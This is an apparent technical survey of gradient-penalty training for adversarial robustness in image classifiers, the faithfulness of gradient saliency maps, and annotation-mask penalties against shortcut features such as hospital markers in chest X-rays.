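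Finlay and Oberman's condition for a safe image combines these considerations. Let $m$ be the network's output for the correct class minus its highest output for any other class, and let $\omega(\epsilon)$ be the largest error of the linear approximation within the budget. No perturbation of size $\epsilon$ can change the prediction if

$$\frac{m - \omega(\epsilon)}{\|\nabla_x m\|_q} \ge \epsilon$$

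Dividing all the class scores by ten makes the gradient ten times smaller, but the fraction stays the same because $m$ and $\omega$ shrink too. A defence that only rescales the outputs therefore does not make the model more robust.

Training can also penalise the curvature of the loss directly. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, found that adversarial training greatly reduces this curvature. They then trained networks with a curvature penalty instead and reported robustness comparable to that of adversarial training.

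### A cheaper penalty

Finlay and Oberman avoided double backpropagation by estimating the gradient's length from two values of the loss. One backward pass gives the direction $d$ of the gradient, scaled to length 1. The algorithm then treats $d$ as fixed and penalises

$$\left(\frac{L(x+hd) - L(x)}{h}\right)^2$$

with a step of $h = 0.01$. An ordinary backward pass can differentiate this expression with respect to the parameters. On CIFAR-10, the method was about 50% faster than double backpropagation.

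The estimate also includes some of the curvature. In the example with the jump in slope, the estimated slope over a step of 0.01 is about 25, so the squared penalty is over 600 instead of 0.01. Finlay and Oberman consider this error an advantage.

They tested 1,000 images per dataset with four attacks, including one that uses no gradients, and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image. Their CIFAR-10 networks used ReLUs, and the penalty here is on the squared L1 norm.

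| Training | Clean accuracy | L-infinity, 2/255 | L-infinity, 8/255 | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% | 2.1 |
| Penalty, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 93.6% | 75.1% | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| Penalty, $\lambda = 1$ | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% | 5.2 |
| Adversarial, 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% | 10.8 |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% | 12.1 |

Finlay and Oberman put the advantage of adversarial training at about 5 points. At 8/255, the network trained for that budget leads by nearly 13 points, although it also loses 7 points of clean accuracy. The attacks may also have missed some adversarial examples. Finlay and Oberman's network trained at 2/255 kept 46% accuracy at 8/255, whereas Aggarwal and colleagues' network with the same training budget kept 14% under ten steps of PGD. The architectures differ, but the ranking of the methods is probably more reliable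 than the absolute figures.

On ImageNet, training with an L2 penalty took 34 hours on four consumer graphics cards, compared with 20 hours for standard training. The penalty raised top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct class is among the network's five best guesses, from 10% to 47% at an L-infinity budget of 2/255. At 8/255 it was only 4%. The ImageNet experiments left out multi-step adversarial training because it was too slow, so there is no direct comparison.

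### ImageNet and smooth activation functions

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues made that comparison five years later with a Swin Transformer, a vision transformer that was then the leading architecture for robustness on ImageNet. They started from an ordinary trained network and continued training for 100 epochs with the loss

$$0.8\,L + 1.2\,\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\,\|\nabla_x L\|_1$$

where $\epsilon$ is 4/255 and $\sigma = 0.225$ adjusts for the scaling of the inputs. For a network trained only on attacked images, the first-order approximation would make both weights 1, so this loss puts somewhat more emphasis on the gradient. The robust accuracies below come from AutoAttack.

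| Training | Clean accuracy | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% | 1.85 |
| Adversarial, 3 steps | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% | 2.94 |

The penalised network never trained on a perturbed image, yet it reached 92% of the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy at 4/255, using 63% of the computing time per batch. The gap between the two networks grows from 0.4 points to 1.2 and then 4.5 as the perturbation budget increases, as expected from a first-order match. Increasing the penalty's weight to 1.4 raised robust accuracy to 52.5% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

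Gradient obfuscation probably does not explain this result. Doubling the number of attack steps raised the success rate by only 0.02 percentage points, and accuracy fell smoothly towards zero as the perturbation budget grew. Examples transferred from the adversarially trained network were also less effective than direct attacks.

Earlier penalties had done much worse on large datasets, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues traced the difference largely to the activation function. They replaced the ReLUs in a ResNet-50 with GELU or SiLU, similar functions without the sharp corner at zero. After brief fine-tuning to restore accuracy, they trained each version with both methods.

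| Activation | Penalty: clean | Penalty: AutoAttack, 4/255 | Adversarial: clean | Adversarial: AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| GELU | 60.3% | 30.0% | 59.3% | 32.6% |
| SiLU | 61.8% | 30.6% | 60.6% | 33.4% |

Training with the penalty requires differentiating the input gradient, which in a ReLU network jumps wherever a neuron switches on or off. The derivative on one side of a jump gives no information about the other side, so a training step may not reduce the penalty at all. Adversarial training only differentiates the loss, and the choice of activation function hardly affected its results. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also found that strong penalties needed an adaptive optimiser such as Adam and a low initial learning rate, and this requirement may also have held back earlier attempts.

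Gradient penalties can make ReLU networks more robust, as both Simon-Gabriel and colleagues and Finlay and Oberman found on CIFAR-10. The problem seems to be optimising a penalty strong enough for larger budgets. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that activation functions with low curvature also help adversarial training by reducing robust overfitting, where robustness on the training images fails to carry over to new ones.

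The remaining gap on ImageNet comes from how the networks behave away from the clean images. On clean images, the penalised and adversarially trained networks had the same average gradient length (0.31 in L2) and similar curvature. Along the path to an adversarial example, both grew faster in the penalised network. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that this network may have overfitted to the clean images, the only places where training measured its gradient. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had seen a related problem on CIFAR-10, where gradients shrank on training images but grew on test images during training.

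In 2026, researchers were still looking for substitutes for multi-step attacks that need less computation. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) penalises sensitivity along a few input directions, which it recomputes at each training step without differentiating with respect to the input. For inputs with 784 values, seven directions accounted for about two thirds of the effect of adversarial perturbations. Training took about as much computation as 2.8 PGD steps, but multi-step adversarial training was substantially better at large perturbation budgets. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) addresses how to keep gradient explanations stable under attack. Instead of explicit curvature penalties, it proposes a less computationally demanding method that relies on the way the training algorithm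 itself limits curvature. Neither paper gives a reason to think that a penalty on clean images now matches adversarial training at large perturbation budgets.

### Robustness and readability in the same networks

Finlay and Oberman tested only robustness. Ross and Doshi-Velez also looked at the gradients, and found them smoother and easier to interpret in penalised networks. They thought adversarial training improved the gradients only slightly, and concluded that its robustness was of a different kind, unrelated to interpretability. Later pictures of gradients from adversarially trained networks contradict this. A likely reason for the difference is that Ross and Doshi-Velez used one-step adversarial training. In Etmann and colleagues' penalised networks, robustness and alignment rose together on ImageNet, but only up to a point on MNIST.

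Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues offer the best evidence on the joint claim because they tested the same ImageNet networks with both AutoAttack and a numerical measure of the gradients. For 10,000 images, they computed the correlation between the logarithm of the saliency map and the logarithm of edge strength. It averaged −0.45 for the standard network and +0.56 for both the penalised and the adversarially trained networks. The standard network's largest derivatives therefore tended to lie in flat parts of the image, and those of the robust networks on edges.

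On this measure, the penalty improves readability as much as adversarial training does, but the measure counts background edges as much as edges on the object. The two networks' gradients also differed, with the adversarially trained network having more derivatives very close to zero, almost all in the green channel. Penalising green more heavily didn't make the network trained with the penalty more robust, and the cause of the difference remains unknown.

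Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues then trained a network to align its gradients with edges, with no penalty on their size. For each image, they picked a class at random, favouring the likely ones, and maximised the cosine similarity between the gradient of that class's score and the image's edge map. The network had 76.8% clean accuracy and 35.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, about 60% of the robust accuracy that adversarial training achieved. The edge map is the same whichever class is picked, so the target doesn't need to show how to change the image towards a class, although the contrast between JARN and Ganz and colleagues' networks might suggest otherwise. The gradients may still have become smaller as a side effect, which would account for some of the robustness.

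In a variation on this experiment, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues aligned the saliency map with the edges instead of the gradient itself. Training succeeded in making the map follow the edges, but the network was not robust. The map leaves out the gradient's signs, and the network had learned gradients whose sizes followed the edges but whose signs flipped rapidly from pixel to pixel.

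## Does a readable gradient show what the network relies on?

A saliency map is readable if people recognise something meaningful in it, and faithful if it shows what the network's prediction depends on. A readable map isn't necessarily faithful, and it doesn't guarantee that the network is robust. For example, an edge detector would produce a readable map for every photo, but the map wouldn't be faithful because the detector doesn't use the network. Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment suggested that a noisy map can be faithful.

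### The same predictions with a different gradient

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, showed that the gradient of a class score can change completely while the predictions stay the same. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same function $g(x)$ to every score has no effect on the probabilities:

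$$\frac{\exp(z_c + g)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j + g)} = \frac{\exp(g)\exp(z_c)}{\exp(g)\sum_j \exp(z_j)} = p_c$$

The gradient of each score changes from $\nabla_x z_c$ to $\nabla_x z_c + \nabla_x g$. Since $g$ can be any differentiable function, the new gradient can look like anything.

Suppose a classifier labels two-pixel images as cat or dog, with a cat score of $x_1$ and a dog score of $-x_1$, so the second pixel has no effect. The table shows this classifier and two altered versions of it at the image (1, 1).

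| | Original | $5x_2$ added to both scores | $x_1$ subtracted from both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat score | $x_1$ | $x_1 + 5x_2$ | 0 |
| Dog score | $-x_1$ | $-x_1 + 5x_2$ | $-2x_1$ |
| Probability of cat | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Gradient of the cat score | (1, 0) | (1, 5) | (0, 0) |
| Gradient of cat score minus dog score | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Gradient of the log-probability of cat | (0.24, 0) | (0.24, 0) | (0.24, 0) |

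All three classifiers give the same probabilities for every image. But in the second, a saliency map of the cat score shows the useless pixel as five times more important than the useful one, and in the third, the map is blank.

The last two rows don't change because the added function cancels. In a score difference, $\nabla_x g$ appears once with each sign. The gradient of a log-probability is $\nabla_x z_c - \sum_j p_j \nabla_x z_j$, and because the probabilities add up to one, the sum subtracts exactly one copy of $\nabla_x g$. The cross-entropy loss is the negative log-probability of the correct class, so its gradient doesn't change either. The argument therefore doesn't apply to the pictures from Tsipras and colleagues, which show loss gradients, but it does apply to saliency maps made from a single class score.

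*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) alters a VGG19 network trained on ImageNet in this way. Heatmaps based on the altered network's scores highlighted the upper left corner for every class, while heatmaps based on its probabilities did not change. The heatmaps were computed from the last convolutional layer rather than the pixels, but the algebra is identical.

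The practical question is how much of such a function ordinary training leaves in the network. Adding the same function to every class score doesn't change the cross-entropy loss, and *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) points out that two training runs could produce the same outputs with very different score gradients. But *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that gradient-based methods localised better when they explained scores rather than probabilities. This may be because gradients of probabilities nearly vanish when the network is confident. Taking the gradient of the difference between the top two scores avoids both problems.

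Loss gradients can also change substantially when the loss itself barely changes. Srinivas and Fleuret add a ripple, $\epsilon\sin(mx)$, to the loss, which changes the loss by at most $\epsilon$ but its slope by up to $m\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001, while the slope can change by 10. This is a weaker objection than the softmax shift, because the altered model behaves differently over very short distances. But an attack could gain only a negligible amount from the ripple, so a robust network could in principle have a noisy gradient.

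### Why are score gradients readable at all?

Srinivas and Fleuret, like Grathwohl and colleagues, interpret a classifier as an energy-based model, in which the class scores define a probability density over images of each class and the gradient of a score points towards more typical images of that class. Srinivas and Fleuret suggested that these gradients look meaningful when the implied density is close to the real one. If so, a readable gradient may show what images of a class look like but reveal little about how the network tells the classes apart.

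Srinivas and Fleuret tested the idea on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with four versions of a ResNet-18. One had standard training. The other three each had an extra loss term, which pulled the score gradients towards the data's true score, made the implied density worse, or penalised the gradient norm. Accuracy ranged from 72.2% to 78.0%. To compare the implied densities, they generated images by following each network's gradient and measured how often a separate classifier recognised the intended class. The rate was 59% for the standard network, 73% with the true-score term, 80% with the gradient-norm penalty and 16% with the term that worsened the density. The gradients ranked similarly by eye, and the network trained to have a worse density had the noisiest ones.

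Srinivas and Fleuret also replaced the pixels with the smallest gradients by the image's mean value and measured the remaining accuracy. If a gradient map is faithful, removing these pixels should do little harm. Networks trained with the density term or the gradient-norm penalty kept more of their accuracy, but they may just tolerate missing pixels better. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore used each of the four networks' gradients to choose which pixels to remove from the standard network's inputs. The standard network kept more accuracy when the pixels were chosen using those two networks' gradients than when they were chosen using its own.

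Srinivas and Fleuret count this in favour of density alignment. It also raises a doubt about the test, because a map computed from one network does not reflect the idiosyncrasies of another. Its success suggests that maps score well largely by finding the object, which most networks need in order to be accurate. Srinivas and Fleuret advise avoiding score gradients for interpretation, or at least using them only with networks trained in one of these two ways.

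### Masking pixels and retraining

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the assumption behind most saliency maps, that pixels with larger gradients matter more to the prediction. Their test, DiffROAR, has four steps:

1. Train a network and rank the pixels of every image by the size of their gradient.
2. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top $k$% of pixels in each image, and another that keeps only the bottom $k$%, with all other pixels set to zero.
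3. Train a new network of the same architecture on each copy.
4. Subtract the test accuracy on the bottom pixels from the test accuracy on the top pixels.

A positive result means that the pixels with large gradients contain more usable information about the class. A random ranking scores zero on average. Retraining matters because a network not trained on images with many blacked-out pixels may fail on them for reasons unrelated to which pixels are missing.

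Shah and colleagues averaged five runs for each setting and found very different results for standard networks:

| Dataset and network | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, two-hidden-layer network | Positive | Positive, and clearly higher |
| Fashion-MNIST, two-hidden-layer network | About the same as a random ranking for most $k$ | Positive |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | Negative for $k$ below 40% | Positive |
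| ImageNet-10, ResNet-18 | Negative for $k$ below 40% | Positive |

ImageNet-10 groups 80,000 ImageNet photos into ten broad classes. On the last two datasets, the pixels ranked lowest by a standard network's gradient were better for learning the classes than those ranked highest. Adversarial training reversed this under both L2 and L-infinity budgets, and larger budgets gave larger differences. These were gradients of the predicted class's score, but loss gradients gave the same pattern, so the softmax shift doesn't explain the pattern.

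The test measures what a new network can learn from the pixels, which isn't quite what the original network used. A standard network may depend on faint patterns spread over many pixels, and keeping only a scattered 10% of the pixels could destroy those patterns. The new network can also learn from the shape of the mask. If a robust gradient traces the outline of a frog, the mask alone shows a frog. Still, a negative result makes it hard to justify using the standard network's map to find the part of a photo that shows the class.

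### A block that cannot matter

Natural photos don't come with a record of which pixels a network used, so Shah and colleagues built a dataset, BlockMNIST, where the answer is known. Each image stacks two blocks. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square pattern of lines that is unrelated to the class. The digit is on top in half of the images and at the bottom in the rest. (Srinivas and colleagues based their digit-and-letter images on this design.)

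Standard and robust networks both reached 99.99% test accuracy, and blanking out the square pattern left almost every prediction unchanged. The standard networks' gradients still highlighted both the pattern and the digit, while the gradients of networks trained against L2 attacks highlighted only the digit. When Shah and colleagues put the digit on top in every image, the standard networks' gradients also highlighted only the digit.

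They call this "feature leakage", meaning that the gradient at one image also marks places where the informative feature appears in other images. They proved that it can happen in a simplified setting where each input consists of $d$ blocks and one block from the first half, chosen at random, contains the signal. For an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, there is a classifier with the largest possible margin whose gradient is equally large on every block in the first half and zero on the rest. The gradient therefore distinguishes blocks that can contain the signal from blocks that never do, but it doesn't show which block contains the signal in a given input.

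Shah and colleagues also trained networks on a version with ten input values, where one of the first five is +1 or −1 (the label) and all the others are zero. The standard network's gradient was equally large on all of the first five inputs. The gradient of a network trained against L-infinity attacks with a budget of 0.35 was clearly largest on the input containing the signal.

Two simple functions show how this can happen. The first adds up the five candidate inputs, so its gradient is 1 on each. If the signal is +1 and the other four inputs are 0, an attacker can lower all five by 0.35, and the total falls from 1 to −0.75. The second function ignores the part of each input between −0.35 and 0.35 and adds up the rest, so its gradient is 1 on the signal and 0 on the four empty inputs. The same attack reduces the signal's contribution from 0.65 to 0.30, but the empty inputs still contribute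 nothing, so the classifier stays correct. Robustness therefore favors networks that ignore small changes where nothing is present. Shah and colleagues left open how this works in real networks.

The first function's gradient is correct, since raising any of the five inputs would raise the output by the same amount. People usually read a saliency map as showing what produced the output, but a gradient measures what would change it. The two can differ even when the gradient is correct, and in these experiments adversarial training brings them closer together.

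### Sparser maps, and more trust in them

Bhusal and colleagues looked at stability, faithfulness and human opinion in the same set of networks. Besides making the maps sparser, adversarial training made them more similar, on average, before and after the addition of random noise to the image. But by another measure, relative output stability, it made them worse. This measure compares the change in a map $\phi$ with the change in the scores $z$, over nearby images $x'$ with the same prediction:

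$$\text{ROS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\|\,(\phi(x) - \phi(x'))\,/\,\phi(x)\,\right\|}{\max\left(\|z(x) - z(x')\|,\ \epsilon_{\min}\right)}$$

The division in the numerator is pixel by pixel, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. Lower values are better, because a high value means that the explanation can change a lot while the network's output hardly changes.

One proposed way to steady the gradient is to blur the network's internal activations during adversarial training. A smoothing block after the first convolutional or residual block applies a 3×3 Gaussian filter to each channel, mixes the channels with learned weights, and adds the result to the original activations. The idea comes from a bound for a single-layer model $H(w \cdot x)$, whose gradient can change by at most $\sup|H''|\,\|w\|^2$ times the distance the input moves. Smoother activations should reduce the curvature,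 so the gradient changes less.

For faithfulness, Bhusal and colleagues used a test called ROAD. It removes the pixels that the map ranks highest, fills the gaps from neighbouring pixels with a little noise, and measures how far the same network's accuracy falls, with no retraining. A higher score means a larger average fall and therefore a more faithful map. These are the results for plain gradients:

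| Dataset | Measure | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Output stability (lower is better) | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| | Faithfulness (higher is better) | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | Output stability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| | Faithfulness | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| ImageNette | Output stability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| | Faithfulness | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

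Smoothing recovered more than half of the lost stability on Fashion-MNIST and ImageNette, but almost none on CIFAR-10. Placing the block later in the CIFAR-10 network gave slightly worse stability than leaving it out. For Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10, the score with smoothing is 4.36 in one table and 4.16 in another that seems to describe the same network, so a difference of 0.01 is too small to interpret.

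The loss of stability may be partly an artefact of the formula. Suppose a small change to an image alters a standard network's map by 10% and its scores by 0.5, while the same change alters a robust network's map by 5% and its scores by 0.1. The ratio is 0.2 for the standard network and 0.5 for the robust one, even though the robust map changed less. The measure therefore penalises robust networks for having stable scores, which they are supposed to have. Sparse maps also contain many entries near zero, and dividing by these inflates the numerator. Finally, because the formula uses raw scores, adding the same function to all of them would change the result without changing any prediction.

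Adversarial training made the maps on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 much sparser, but faithfulness fell by 0.01 on one dataset and rose by 0.03 on the other. Shah and colleagues' results would suggest a much larger benefit. ROAD tests the trained network, while DiffROAR measures what a new network can learn, so a clearer outline of the object could raise DiffROAR scores far more than ROAD scores. Comparing ROAD scores between networks is also risky, because some networks lose accuracy faster than others whichever pixels are missing.

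Bhusal and colleagues then showed plain-gradient maps from all three kinds of network to 65 graduate students with at least a year of experience in computer vision. The maps were for images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The students did not know which network had produced each map, and they rated two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
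|---|---|---|---|
| The map is sufficient to understand the decision | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| The map makes me trust the classification | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |

When students compared the maps side by side, 58% found the smoothed network's map the easiest to understand, 27% chose the adversarially trained network's, and 15% chose the standard network's. Students described some of the adversarially trained network's maps as sharp but incomplete.

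These ratings measure readability, because the students had no way to check what any of the networks had used. A map can look sufficient because it highlights what a person would have looked at. Adversarial training raised trust by a full point on a five-point scale, on the same two datasets where measured faithfulness hardly changed. If that pattern holds elsewhere, cleaner maps could make people more confident in explanations that are little more faithful.

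### Do robust networks use the right features?

Even a perfectly faithful gradient map can show that a network classifies birds by the water behind them. The water is a shortcut feature, meaning one that predicts the label in the training data but not where the model will be used. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found that adversarial training often makes networks rely more on shortcut features.

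They began with linear regression on normally distributed data. The target depends only on "core" features, and "spurious" features are correlated with those. If $\sigma_\theta^2$ is the average squared error of the weights $\theta$ on clean data, the average squared error under attack is

$$c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2 + \left(c_1\sigma_\theta + \epsilon\|\theta\|_q\right)^2$$

where $c_1 = \sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$, $c_2 = 1 - c_1^2$, and $\|\theta\|_q$ is the dual norm of the attack. The input gradient of a linear model is its weights, so this is again a penalty on the size of the gradient.

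Suppose a spurious feature is nearly a copy of the core feature. Putting all the weight on the core feature, (1, 0), gives an L2 norm of 1. Splitting it equally, (0.5, 0.5), gives almost the same predictions with an L2 norm of 0.71, so an L2 attacker can do 29% less damage because they have to divide a fixed budget between two features. An L-infinity attacker can change both features by the full budget, so the damage depends on the dual (L1) norm, which is 1 either way.

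L-infinity training favors the spurious feature only if that feature varies on a larger scale. If its values are three times as large, a weight of 1/3 gives the same predictions and cuts the L1 norm of the weights to a third. A large, high-contrast background could well be such a feature.

Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 robust ImageNet networks, covering two ResNet sizes, L2 and L-infinity training, and five budgets for each. Several tests measured how much the networks relied on backgrounds:

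- **Swapped backgrounds (ImageNet-9).** The test compares accuracy when an object has a background from its own class with accuracy when the background is random. The drop was larger than in the standard network for nine of the ten L2-trained networks and five of the ten L-infinity-trained ones. For a ResNet-50 with an L2 budget of 5, accuracy fell by 18.9% of its starting value, compared with 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50.
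- **Birds on land and water (Waterbirds).** In 95% of the training images, land birds appear on land and water birds on water. Moayeri and colleagues kept each network's features fixed and trained only a new final layer. The gap between images with the usual background and images with the wrong one grew for all ten L2-trained networks and six of the L-infinity-trained ones.
- **Noise on the object or the background.** L2 training made networks less sensitive to noise on the object, relative to noise elsewhere, on two datasets. L-infinity training did so on only one of them.
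- **Photos taken in people's homes (ObjectNet).** These show household objects in unusual places and positions. Robust networks lost more accuracy here than their lower ImageNet accuracy would predict. They didn't on images with blur or noise added, where the link between object and background stays intact.

The evidence for L2 training is consistent and agrees with the theory, but the L-infinity result of five or six networks out of ten is about what chance would give. Santurkar and colleagues' horse and zebra classifiers gave the opposite result, with the L-infinity-trained one responding to the blue sky, but they tested only one pair of networks.

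A shortcut can even improve robustness. Moayeri and colleagues slightly raised the red or green values of CIFAR-10 images so that the tint predicted which half of the classes an image belonged to. Networks trained on images with a stronger link between tint and class were more accurate under attack, as long as the test images had the same link. A robustness benchmark with the same shortcuts as the training data would therefore give higher scores to networks that use them.

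Later work found that the effect of L-infinity perturbations depends on the data. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) trained a linear classifier on clean data, used its gradient to perturb the data once, and trained a second classifier on the perturbed data. L-infinity perturbations reduced reliance on the spurious feature in a broad range of cases when that feature was moderately correlated with the label. When the correlation was very strong, they helped only if the core feature was easy to learn, meaning that its two classes were well separated compared with their spread. Ordinary adversarial training on the same data behaved similarly. These results show that the harm isn't inevitable, but all of the data was synthetic, so they don't show how often real photographs meet the conditions.

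Even when a sparse gradient accurately shows what the network relies on, relying on so few inputs is a weakness. *Releasing Inequality Phenomenon in ℓ∞-norm Adversarial Training via Input Gradient Distillation* (2023) cites earlier evidence that L-infinity training concentrates importance on a small share of the input values, and that this makes networks less reliable. A gradient that highlights only a few pixels is easier to read, but a network that depends on those few has less other information to use when they change.

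A clear gradient on the background can therefore accurately show that the network relies on a shortcut. If a robust network classifies a gull in a meadow as a land bird and its gradient traces the grass, the map is readable and may well be accurate, and the fault lies in the network. In Srinivas and colleagues' terms, the grass is part of the signal. Making the gradient smaller, sparser or smoother doesn't identify grass as the wrong evidence. Someone who knows which parts of the image should matter has to supply that information.

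## How does a gradient penalty teach a network which inputs to ignore?

Several rules often fit a training set equally well, so a network can't learn from the labels alone which rule people have in mind. A masked gradient penalty adds that information. Someone marks the inputs that shouldn't affect a prediction, and the training loss penalises the network's input gradient there.

### A pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals

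Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random one without it. A network trained on both systems had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two systems, but only 0.815 on X-rays from a third system, in Indiana.

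Much of the higher figure came from recognising the hospital. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. Within a single hospital system, where this ranking doesn't help, the network's AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues built datasets with 10,000 patients from each system and varied only how common pneumonia was in each.

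| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same two systems | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the hospital predicted the diagnosis more strongly, the network did better on familiar hospitals and worse in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because the data had only 39 pneumonia cases, but the gap in the last two rows is too large to be chance.

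A separate network could identify the hospital system for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Covering the token would not have hidden the hospital system, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH X-ray were each enough to identify the system with at least 95% certainty.

These results don't show that the pneumonia network used the tokens. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) tested directly whether networks that detect COVID-19 use similar markers. Swapping the markers between positive and negative X-rays changed the predictions more than swapping random patches of the same size did.

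*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) calls this reliance on shortcut features shortcut learning. In its toy example, stars always appear in the top right or bottom left of a picture, and moons in the other two corners. A small network learned the positions, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. Shape and position fit the training pictures equally well, so nothing in the data favored shape. The paper adds that very large datasets usually contain shortcuts too. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) still describes shortcuts as a risk to patient safety.

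### The annotation mask and the loss

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, proposed giving the network the missing information as an annotation mask. The mask $A$ has one entry for every input value of every training example. $A_{nd} = 1$ means that input $d$ should not matter to the prediction for example $n$, and $A_{nd} = 0$ means that the network is free to use it. The loss has three terms:

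$$\sum_n -\log p_{n,y_n} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_n \sum_d \left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log p_{nk}\right)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_i \theta_i^2$$

Here $p_{nk}$ is the probability the network gives class $k$ for example $n$. The first term, the cross-entropy, rewards "right answers", the masked gradient penalty that follows rewards "right reasons", and the last term is ordinary weight decay. An example with no annotation has a mask of zeros and contributes nothing to the penalty. A mask of all ones penalises the whole gradient, much like double backpropagation.

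Ross and colleagues mark the inputs that should not matter, where the correct gradient is zero for every image. They decided against marking the relevant inputs and increasing the gradient there, because that gradient should often be small and its correct size isn't known in advance. In a two-class logistic model with weights $w$, for instance, the gradient of the predicted probability is $p(1-p)w$, which is $0.25w$ at $p = 0.5$ but only about $0.01w$ at $p = 0.99$, and both values can be correct.

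Deleting the marked inputs would be simpler, but Ross and colleagues wanted a soft penalty because people make mistakes when they draw masks. Deletion would also require a mask for every new image, whereas the penalty needs masks only during training. A single mask for the whole dataset would avoid that problem, but an input irrelevant in one image may matter in another. Randomly altering the marked inputs during training is another option, but it requires deciding which alterations are realistic for each kind of data.

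The method also requires explaining every annotated example at every training step, which rules out slow explanation methods. LIME, a popular one, perturbs an input many times and fits a simple model to the changes in the prediction. On 784-pixel images, LIME took 1.54 seconds per explanation, while an input gradient took 0.000045 seconds.

### The penalty in a model with two inputs

Take a logistic model that gives one class the probability $p$ and the other $1-p$, with weights $w = (w_1, w_2)$. The gradient of $\log p$ is $(1-p)w$, and the gradient of $\log(1-p)$ is $-pw$. Adding them gives

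$$\nabla_x\left[\log p + \log(1-p)\right] = (1-2p)\,w$$

With weights $(1, 3)$ and $p = 0.9$, this gradient is $(-0.8, -2.4)$. If the mask marks only the second input, the penalty is $2.4^2 = 5.76$ before multiplying by $\lambda_1$. The weight on the first input adds nothing, however large it is.

At $p = 0.5$ the penalty is zero whatever the weights. The same happens with $C$ classes, where the summed gradient is

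$$\nabla_x \sum_k \log p_k = \sum_j (1 - C\,p_j)\,\nabla_x z_j$$

Every coefficient is zero when all classes are equally likely. Ross and colleagues' conference slides describe the summed log-probabilities as a measure of the prediction's distance from "total uncertainty", so the penalty measures how much a marked input can change the network's certainty. The coefficients also add up to zero, so adding the same function to every class score leaves the penalty unchanged, even though it can make a score's gradient look like anything.

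Penalising the loss gradient instead gives a different pattern. If $p$ is the probability of the correct class, the loss gradient is $-(1-p)w$. With the same weights and mask, the two penalties are:

| Probability of the correct class | Summed log-probabilities | Loss gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.76 | 7.29 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.25 |
| 0.9 | 5.76 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 8.64 | 0.0009 |

The loss-gradient penalty shrinks as the model becomes confident in the right label. This makes it less useful for removing a shortcut, which makes the model confident and right on the training data. The summed version still penalises the shortcut in that case, but it gives no penalty at $p = 0.5$, on the decision boundary, even if a small change in a marked input can flip the prediction.

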